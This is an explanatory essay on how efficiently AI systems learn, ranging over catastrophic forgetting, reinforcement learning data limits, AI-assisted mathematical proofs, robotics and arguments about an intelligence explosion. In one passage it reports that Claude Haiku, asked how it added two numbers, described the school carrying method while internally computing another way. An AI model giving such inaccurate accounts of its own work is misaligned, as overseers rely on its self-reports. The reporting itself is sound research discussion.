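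Separately trained networks also seem to become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT compared language models with image models using a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the other pictures that an image model represented as most similar to it, and the other captions that a language model represented as most similar to its caption. They then checked how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models agreed more with the image models, which would make sense if both were learning the structure of the same world. However, the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers were unsure whether to call that strong or weak.

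In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues found a clearer difference between language models and people. They used 1,049 words in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from 1970s psychology experiments. When they grouped the words by how similarly the models represented them, the groups matched the human categories far better than chance. The models were much worse at matching people's judgments of which members are typical, for instance that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers also scored each set of categories on how compactly it summarises its members and how much detail it loses. The models' groups were more efficient by this measure than the human ones. Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories keep extra detail because people use them for many purposes.

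The main comparison in the first version of the study used the representations that enter a model's first layer, before the model has processed a word in context. That suits experiments in which people saw single words, but it leaves out most of the model. A weak match between these representations and typicality doesn't show that later layers lack information about typicality.

Kumar and colleagues, who compared the two networks that draw a skull, suspect a deeper disorder, which they call a fractured entangled representation. The network stores one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected pieces (fractured) and mixes together things that should be independent (entangled), so changing one weight distorts several parts of the picture. In the orderly network, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close one eye. The disorder would show up only when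 the weights changed, as they do in further training.

Language models probably contain both kinds of organisation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and the other works out that it ends in 5. This is more of a patchwork than the method taught in school, but the model reuses parts of it. The features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also helped it predict the year of a journal volume. When someone asked Haiku how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. This is another case where a model's explanation doesn't match what it does, although here the answer was correct.

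### Keeping what has been learned

By default, a language model loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends. Dwarkesh Patel described this problem in an essay that Mowshowitz discussed in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad until he had rewritten about four paragraphs. They then became useful, but the next session started from nothing. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next.

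Mowshowitz thought much of this was a matter of using the tools better. Patel could have given the model a collection of his earlier corrections at the start of each session. Patel's other example was Claude Code, a programming assistant, which sometimes undid an improvement after condensing its record of the work, because the summary had left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason into the program as a comment, as human programmers do. Notes work well for anything someone can put into words, but are less suitable for skills like playing the saxophone, which depend on many small adjustments.

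A model can instead learn a concept by changing its weights, but this can damage what it has already learned. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. The network quickly lost the first skill while learning the second. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights store many things, and training changes them to reduce error on the new examples without protecting older knowledge.

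One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Another, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2017, is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The network then minimises

error on the new task + (λ / 2) × the sum over all weights of Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Here *F* estimates how important each weight was for the old tasks, and λ sets how strongly to protect the important weights. A large λ preserves old knowledge but makes it harder for the network to learn anything new.

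How much a language model forgets depends heavily on the training method. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on general knowledge questions it could previously answer. Its score fell by 89% when they adjusted all the weights and by 71% when they used a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. It fell by only 11% when they gave the model a large store of memory slots and updated just the few that each fact used most. Also in 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples, even when both teach a new task equally well. Reinforcement learning tends to strengthen answers the model already sometimes gives, so it changes the model less.

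Long training can also make a network worse at learning. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard networks trained on thousands of tasks in a row gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. Repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units prevented this.

People forget too, but learning a second language doesn't normally erase the first within days. A long-standing explanation is that the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the cortex absorbs them slowly while the brain replays them alongside older memories. A language model with a file of notes has something like the fast system, but the notes don't become part of its weights unless a developer trains it on them.

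In late 2026, leading AI systems still rely mainly on records of this kind. GPT-6 Astra's results in the ARC-AGI-3 games show that this approach can work well, but that its success depends heavily on what the record contains. The games are short, so they do not test whether a system can keep improving at a job for months, as a new employee does.

Mowshowitz quotes a reply to Patel from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt sees no difference in kind between reinforcement learning and the way people learn at work, which is to notice that something went well or badly and adjust. He thinks AI models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but that they are improving at both. Patel's examples and Greenblatt's reply date from 2025, before the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3.

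Fixed weights keep a model's concepts stable between updates, but they also preserve its mistakes, which is why the same trick could beat KataGo game after game. A system that kept changing its weights during use could correct such mistakes, but each change could also alter concepts that its developers had already tested.

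## Whether inefficient learning caps what AI can do

An AI system that learns inefficiently can still become very good at a task. KataGo trained on more games of Go than anyone could play in a lifetime, and in ordinary play it is now stronger than any human champion. Anyone who argues that inefficient learning limits what a system can do therefore has to explain why it would stay limited after its developer has paid for all the training it needs.

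### Skills that need their own data

The best explanation is that training a model in one skill may do little to help it learn another. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes current models as a patchwork of separately taught skills. The firms that supply training data advertise for lawyers to write realistic merger reviews, consultants to write exemplary market research, and dozens of other narrow specialists. Patel says this industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. If every skill needs its own experts, a model will be good only at the skills somebody has paid to teach it.

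Reinforcement learning might seem to avoid this problem, because the model generates its own attempts. But it can only strengthen attempts that sometimes succeed. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares the scores of a group of attempts at the same task. It calculates

advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing. When each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

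1 − (1 − p)^n

In a thousand attempts, a model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds one time in a million has a 0.1% chance. Patel concludes that developers need worked examples from experts in every field to get a model to the point where practice can help.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some support for this view. It examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and where companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five tries at writing working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, possibly because recent training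 had not focused on tasks of this kind. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

Patel also points out that the best freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the leading ones when he wrote. He argues that this is because data drives most progress and rivals can copy it by collecting a leading model's answers. This is weaker evidence, because rivals can also catch up by reading published methods and hiring researchers from other companies.

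Some skills clearly carry over to new tasks. GPT-6 Astra learned the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games without data from those games, although OpenAI may have trained it on similar ones. Keeping good notes and testing one idea at a time help with many tasks, so a company does not have to pay to train these skills again in every field. The claim that AI systems are skilled only where they have training data therefore depends on such general skills being few.

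### Sharing the cost of learning

Patel himself does not think that inefficient learning makes AI useless. He imagines a person who has to read every public program on the website GitHub before she can program competently. Nobody would train her, because she would be old before she finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model this way once and then run as many copies as its customers want. The cost of each use is

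training cost / number of uses + cost of running the model once

Inefficient learning matters little for common tasks but a great deal for rare ones, because the cost of training is spread over fewer uses. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model some skill. If customers use the skill a billion times, training adds one cent to the cost of each use. If they use it a thousand times, training adds $10,000 to each use, and hiring an expert is probably cheaper.

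Jobs differ in how much predictable work they involve and how many unfamiliar problems they present. Patel's examples of predictable work are the jobs of bank tellers and travel agents, and older software took over much of that work. He thinks software engineers deal with unfamiliar problems every day, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

The evidence on programming is mixed. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the changes by AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Tests like these are easy to use in training, but what a particular project's maintainers want is harder to turn into a score. By July, however, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, but the increase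 shows that inefficient learners can contribute a great deal to a job that Patel considers unpredictable.

### Mathematics as a test

An open problem in mathematics is an extreme case of a rare task. No expert can write out a solution for the training data, and the problem needs solving only once. If AI could do only what its training data demonstrated, it could not solve such problems.

In 2026, AI solved many of them. On May 20, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, this was the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes another case. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that everyone who had worked on the problem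 began with the same standard moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula well known in related areas, which no one had thought to apply to this problem. Its written proof was poor, so Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman had to work out its main idea and shorten it.

Many mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to need more than this. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

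Here *s* can be a complex number, and mathematicians extend the function to values of *s* for which the sum has no finite value. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, every *s* for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from its expected value. As Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October, he still thought the problem was beyond AI.

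That same month, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but that this one needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Experts have worked through this proof, so Dunn's judgment is good evidence that it relies on existing ideas.

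Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the full Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which he released on November 20. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

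*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains how the argument works. The hardest part is to show that certain sums over the primes up to *x* stay below

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

for every *x* between *Y* and *Y*^(3/2), where *Y* can be as large as one likes and ε as small as one likes. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push one of these sums above the limit, so there can be no such zero. The zeta function has a symmetry that would pair any zero with a real part below 1/2 with one above it, which rules those out too. To prove the limit, Claude and Alpöge used chains of about √x theta lifts, an established operation that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. They combined these with other established tools from number theory.

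### New concepts or new combinations

Nobody yet understands the whole proof, so it is too early to be sure what it needed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On a first look, Tao saw in it much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a large body of links between number theory and other fields.

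Zador, a neuroscientist, tried to measure this breadth by having Claude sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic, based on the names of files and of the results in them. He reports that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the Riemann proof that required a new type of mathematics.

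It may still have contained new ideas. In August, Claude had already made progress on another question about the zeta function. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, James Maynard of Oxford said that this question had been "in need of a new real idea", which the AI seemed to have provided. The difference between a new concept and a new combination is also partly a matter of degree. A group, one of the most important concepts in mathematics, is a set with an operation that obeys a few rules, and all of those parts are older than the concept. A chain of √x theta lifts likewise uses a known operation in what seems to be a completely new way.

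A learner can achieve a lot by combining known techniques in new ways. There are 19,600 ways to choose three techniques from 50, but about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000. Even a mathematician who needed only one example of each technique would not have time to learn the techniques of every field. The huge amount of training that makes a model an inefficient learner also gives it this breadth. Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search with which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But there are too many combinations to try each one in depth, so the model must also have learned which ones are promising.

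Torres notes that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's 377 October results came from a single prompt. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, and the October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

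### A search that depends on an older idea

The day before Alpöge's announcement, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column, described a problem on which AI had made less progress. It concerns elliptic curves, which are equations of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b

The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. In 2006, Noam Elkies found a curve with a rank of at least 28, and he and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to 29 in 2024. Since August 2026, searches using AI have raised it to 32. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist and one of the leading searchers, estimates that he and others have examined about 10^19 curves. They have found only three with a rank of at least 32.

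All the new curves come from a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three record curves, thinks this question needs "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week after August, but that did not happen. Weekly records would have suggested that somebody had a method for producing ever higher ranks.

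The curves show that extensive searching does not automatically produce a new idea. They are weaker evidence that AI cannot have new ideas, because no person has had the idea needed here either. Li has also found several other surfaces that work about as well as the one Elkies found. Until October, mathematicians would have said much the same about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

### How checking makes up for unreliability

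A long proof should be very difficult for a system whose concepts are unstable, since one mistake can ruin it. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a thousand-step proof has only a 0.004% chance of being entirely right. But if a program such as the proof checker Lean catches every mistake, the model can try again. With up to five independent tries at each step, the chance that the proof fails falls to about one in ten million. Real mistakes are not fully independent, and a model might make the same one on every try. Still, a checker lets a system produce reliable results even when it is not reliable at each step.

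This advantage extends beyond mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about advanced AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up most where programs can check the answers. His view also implies that the proofs are less informative about work where nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right.

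Some critics deny that the Riemann result is a full success even in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, which 17 million lines of Lean do not. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is a serious complaint about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't challenge the claim that AI can solve the hardest problems. People may also come to understand the proof. Within two days, Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, though the guide does not prove thirteen hypotheses on which its central inequality depends.

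### Driving and robotics

Physical work lacks most of the advantages of mathematics. A developer can run a thousand attempts at a proof at once on a thousand processors. A robot arm that takes a minute for each attempt needs almost 17 hours for a thousand, and someone may have to put the objects back each time. Simulated practice is faster, but it is hard to simulate how cloth folds or how a wet plate slips. The internet has plenty of video but very little record of the forces and movements a robot has to produce.

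People quickly learn to do useful things with a robot arm by remote control, so the machinery is not the main obstacle. No program can yet control the arm as well as a person does, and Patel thinks this is why robots such as Unitree's humanoid G1 are not already doing all kinds of useful work.

Driving is a physical skill that fits the shared-cost argument fairly well. One program can serve a whole fleet, and nearly every trip involves the same basic tasks, so it can be worth paying for millions of hours of experience. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with no one at the wheel, and by the company's own analyses they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

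AI systems still have trouble with rare events. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and the requests piled up. Most people have never driven through a citywide power cut either, but they can usually work out what to do.

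Household work consists of many tasks that differ from one home to the next, and few of them would justify spending nearly as much as it costs to teach a car to drive. A robot that learned to work in a new kitchen from a single demonstration would be far more useful than one that needed thousands, so efficient learning probably matters more here than in mathematics.

### Uneven abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single correct answer to how intelligent a system is if it can prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot tidy a kitchen. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

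A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 30 in manual work, while a person scores 40 and 90. If mathematics has a weight of *w* and manual work a weight of 1 − *w*, the machine has the higher total when

95w + 30(1 − w) > 40w + 90(1 − w)

which is true when *w* is more than about 0.52. Somebody who gives the two kinds of work equal weight will rank the person higher, and somebody who gives mathematics 55% will rank the machine higher.

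Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI's intelligence strange, unlike the familiar human kind, because it combines strengths and weaknesses that rarely occur together in people. They discuss image programs that mistake one object for another after changes too small for a person to see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people do not notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs lack the relevant concepts, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they are unintelligent.

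On this view, neither a bizarre failure, such as KataGo's blind spot, nor a brilliant result in one field, such as the Riemann proof, is enough to show how much general ability a system has. A failure is still evidence about the task in question, though, and failures across a wide range of tasks would count against general ability even on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition. An opponent who knows about an isolated weakness can also use it to win, as KataGo's losses show.

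*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general either. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and handling objects. These tasks feel easy to people but are harder for computers than chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary computers play much better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

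Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk object that the human brain is general in another sense, since it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but most of those problems don't matter to anyone. Human ability is still wide across the tasks that people care about. The same person can learn to drive, cook, comfort a child and do a job that did not exist when she was born.

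Efficient learning also remains important in their paper. They want researchers to aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important, and propose measuring progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. By that standard, a machine that needed separate experts for every skill would still have a serious weakness, no matter how specialised people are.

### What is left of the first premise

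The first premise of the argument from concepts to risk was that the highest intelligence needs concepts that a learner acquires from few examples, applies generally, combines freely and holds steady. The mathematical results are strong evidence that learning from few examples is not required in every field. Claude acquired its mathematical knowledge from vastly more text than a mathematician reads, yet it helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. It may have learned new concepts quickly during its months of work with Alpöge, but it did not need to learn as efficiently as a human in its earlier training.

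The claim that free combination matters is much better supported, because mathematicians say these proofs required finding new connections between known ideas. Holding concepts steady matters less than the premise implies when a program can catch mistakes. It matters more when mistakes may go unnoticed, such as in a conversation with a patient.

Learning from few examples still matters when examples are scarce because each attempt is slow or dangerous, nobody can quickly tell whether it succeeded, or the situation will never occur again. Doctors facing a new disease and governments in an unfamiliar crisis have this problem. Current AI may be at a disadvantage in such work, but the evidence does not show that the disadvantage is permanent. Patel expects AI companies to try to remove it by automating AI research and then having the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn.

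## Whether such systems could lead to superintelligence

If AI companies manage to automate AI research, each generation of AI could speed up work on the next. Such rapid, self-reinforcing progress is called an intelligence explosion. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel complains that some people dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research at all, while others assume that the result must be something godlike. He leaves a further question for a later essay: whether AI that learns less efficiently than people can solve the remaining research problems. Other writers have tried to answer it, and they reach very different conclusions although they all start from this inefficiency in learning.

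### A problem without a known solution

Some sceptics argue that superintelligence is far off because general intelligence requires learning new skills quickly, nobody knows how to build a system that does this, and making current systems larger will not help. They often cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play, and then practised against versions of itself for an estimated 13,300 years of play, according to a LessWrong discussion that included the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. A person who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates about 3.3 years of play, so AlphaStar needed roughly 4,000 times as much.

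The sceptics add that AlphaStar stopped learning when its training ended. Human players keep inventing new strategies, and a program with fixed weights cannot adapt to them. Research, they argue, changes even more than StarCraft does. They conclude that an AI that learns slowly cannot be a real researcher, and that it makes little sense to expect it to invent an AI that learns fast.

A system that learns inefficiently can still learn quickly if a company can simulate the task. AlphaStar got through 13,300 years of practice in 44 days by playing a huge number of games at once. Language models also produced new mathematical proofs in 2026, so sceptics can no longer argue, as they could in 2025, that these models have not produced a single correct new idea in any field.

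The sceptics are still right that nobody knows how to make AI learn as efficiently as people, but that is little evidence of how long it will take to find out. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and within about a year every leading company was training its models in a similar way. A better learning method could spread just as quickly once someone finds it, though nobody can say when that will be.

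Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, agrees that the weakness is serious. In an interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (Patel, 2025), he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem. But he treats it as a solvable research problem. He runs a company that aims to build superintelligence, and he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

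A week later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asked why people who expect human-like AI soon are so enthusiastic about teaching models to use web browsers and spreadsheets one skill at a time. If a human-like learner were close, it could pick up such skills at work and the effort would be wasted. This is a good reason to doubt that current training methods will produce such a learner directly. The objection is weaker against a company that teaches its models mainly the skills of AI research, in the hope that the models will find a better method.

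### The brain as proof of a better algorithm

Brains learn efficiently, so an efficient way of learning must exist. Byrnes thinks that AI researchers haven't discovered it yet and that it will need surprisingly little computing power. He guesses that a system as capable and as fast as a person would need only about "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics processor in a home computer, even to learn everything from scratch.

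This is a bold claim. If such a processor performs 10^14 operations a second, it would perform about 6 × 10^22 in 18 years. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly 350 times as many. If Byrnes is right, whoever found the algorithm would already have enough computing power to run it many times over. Progress could then be very sudden, and slow improvement in today's systems would give little warning of it.

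Byrnes's guess rests mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need. He also doubts that existing methods for learning from less data are much like human learning. Programs such as EfficientZero need little real experience because they practise in their own simulations. Byrnes compares them with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which played 40 million games against itself. Even if AlphaZero had needed just 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million games important for understanding how it learns. A person who replays a chess game in her head is not paying attention to anything else, so her mental practice replaces other experience.

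Another participant in the discussion asked whether people might run unconscious simulations much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. He grants that the view of the brain as just an enormous language model is coherent, but rejects it because brains keep learning throughout life, they plan with a model of the world, and the cortex's circuits do not look like a transformer's layers.

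The LessWrong post that Byrnes was commenting on argues that an efficient learner will probably need more computing than current systems, because most known methods of learning from less data do more computing per example. It estimates that training human-level AI would take at least 1,000 times as much computing as the best gaming GPU can provide. This does not refute Byrnes, because known methods are a poor guide to undiscovered ones. But his own figure depends on disputed views about which of the brain's activities count as useful computing. Even if the brain's learning method is simple enough to fit in the genome, it could still take an enormous amount of computing to run.

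The post originally said that Byrnes and the sceptics reached nearly opposite conclusions. Byrnes replied that the two views sounded compatible to him, since both hold that current AI lacks something fundamental. They disagree about how hard they expect the missing idea to be to find, and the existence of brains does not settle that question.

### Data that does not exist yet

A better algorithm would not be enough if there were nothing for it to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is the situation for most tasks. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He was responding to predictions such as that of Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate AI research from end to end and thinks it is nearly impossible to forecast what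 would follow. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but he denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. His argument has five steps:

1. Most skills take practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no data that their models could practise on.
3. More efficient learning cannot fix this, because in most cases the data does not exist.
4. Simulations and artificial data cannot fix it either.
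5. So AI will become superhuman in most fields only by working in them, throughout the economy.

Reed argues that AI systems need practice, and points to how uneven their abilities are. He describes models that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, which has described an engineer spending a week on each task to correct one observed failure. In May 2026, he wrote that he had seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning teaches general skills. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games four months later is evidence that reinforcement learning can do so. Astra still had to practice by trying things out in each game, but it needed very little practice.

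Reed's claim about missing data has better support. The internet contains many descriptions of jobs and much advice about them, but few step-by-step records of people doing them. Programming is an exception because the work itself is text. There is no comparable public record of people raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group. Reed compares training a language model for such tasks to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion, which Claude can write about persuasively but isn't much good at playing. The models that defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it had a similar problem.

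Learning even a thousand times as much from each example makes no difference if there is no data. Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. But the amount of relevant data is rarely zero. A new employee has no record of her particular job, but she learns it from a manual, experience of related work and a few weeks of mistakes. A machine that learned as efficiently would also need to start the job before it became good at it, but it might not need long. This step of the argument therefore shows that AI must learn by doing the work, but not that this would be slow.

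Reed gives two reasons why simulations would fail. One is that AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether their models were improving at a task the researchers did not understand. They could see scores rise on a test of restaurant management, for example, but only running a restaurant would show whether the test measured the right thing. Programming already has this problem, since project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass automatic tests.

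The other reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what people want becomes known only when they choose between real options, so no simulation built beforehand can contain it. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes of play. This is a sound argument against relying on thought alone. But human companies also have to put a product on sale to find out whether people want it, so the argument does not show that AI would learn less from the result than they do.

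*Limits to Learning* similarly argues that a lack of data limits learning in the real world. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human play within days because playing against itself gave it almost unlimited data, and the real world offers nothing similar. The essay also recalls European explorers who died in the Arctic because their intelligence could not make up for not knowing how the Inuit built shelters and hunted. However, the explorers could have learned this from the Inuit without centuries of trial and error.

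A reader of Reed's essay replied that companies will put AI to work in the easiest industries first and that models may generalise much better once their data is varied enough. Reed would not object to the first point. He does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects the world to look very different in 50 years. He accepts that an AI company could build its own factories and record its workers with cameras and motion sensors. But he claims that progress outside programming and AI research will depend on slow, expensive and visible work of this kind.

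### Slowing an intelligence explosion without stopping it

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts much of this but still expects very fast progress. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects three phases. In the first, companies improve AI until it matches people at AI research. In the second, AI rapidly improves its own software inside a data centre, with roughly constant computing power. In the third, it learns the many other jobs in the economy.

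Forethought thinks that a shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase. There is a lot of code to learn from, but few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. The second phase begins around the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. People and AI have different strengths, so together they might then do ten times as much research work as people alone. In a rough calculation, Forethought assumes that software progress grows with the square root of the amount of this work, the other half of the contribution coming from computing power:

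10^0.5 ≈ 3

This would make software progress about three times as fast and AI progress as a whole about twice as fast.

AI would still learn less efficiently than people at this point, and would make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge. Much of that knowledge comes from human writing. A current model understands the transformer because it was trained on a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. When AI invents a successor to the transformer, no such material about it will exist yet. The AI could then fall back below the human level, because it would have mastered only the old methods. Forethought calls this setback the paradigm tax.

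Adding the AI's own paper about the discovery to its next round of training would help only a little, since an inefficient learner needs to see an idea used in many different contexts. A company could have the AI write many varied examples, improve how well it learns from its input, or work on better training methods. All of these take time and computing. He and colleagues found a similar problem on a small scale. Their models could use a newly taught fact in one kind of inference but needed much more training to use it in another. Astra's games suggest a smaller burden, since it could work with rules it had only just discovered as long as it kept good notes. But a new branch of AI research is much more complicated than a game.

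The other slowdown Forethought expects is in data quality. Companies now improve their training data partly by paying experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the experts, it can no longer improve by copying them. It can still think for a long time about a problem and then train on its best answer, or practise on problems that are easier to check than to solve, but both are harder than collecting experts' work.

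Forethought argues that such obstacles would lengthen each stage without preventing acceleration. Suppose it would take four months to go from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of human data makes both stages 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months, so the second stage still takes a quarter as long as the first.

The calculation depends on the obstacle affecting both stages equally. If it left the earlier stage unchanged and made the later one four times as long, each would take four months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought expects equal effects because AI cannot rely on human examples in either stage. This seems right once AI is well beyond human methods, but less convincing at the start, when new techniques still resemble ones people have written about. The slowdown might therefore grow for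 a while before it levels off.

Forethought also argues that, unlike past progress, the explosion would not need ever more data, because better software achieves the same ability with less data and less computing. But it concedes that much of the measured improvement in software may really be improvement in data. The experiments in which newer text saved far more computing than newer recipes support that concession. If the past gains came mostly from data that people produced, forecasts that extend them into a period without human help are too optimistic.

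A shortage of computing power worries Forethought more than a shortage of data. Whether progress accelerates depends on a number called *r*, which says how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, the time each doubling of efficiency takes, compared with the one before, is

2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 1.4, each doubling takes about 18% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Forethought notes that some improvements work well only in larger training runs. If algorithms would have improved half as fast without growth in computing, *r* is half as large as past progress suggests, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Forethought's confident conclusion about data therefore does not extend to computing.

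### Perfecting a learning algorithm in a data centre

Reed and Forethought disagree most directly about whether AI could develop an efficient way of learning before it leaves the data centre. An AI that did so could learn each job on arrival instead of needing to know everything in advance. Reed doubts that this is possible. He argues that to judge which learning algorithm is better, researchers need a varied set of real problems, such as evolution had.

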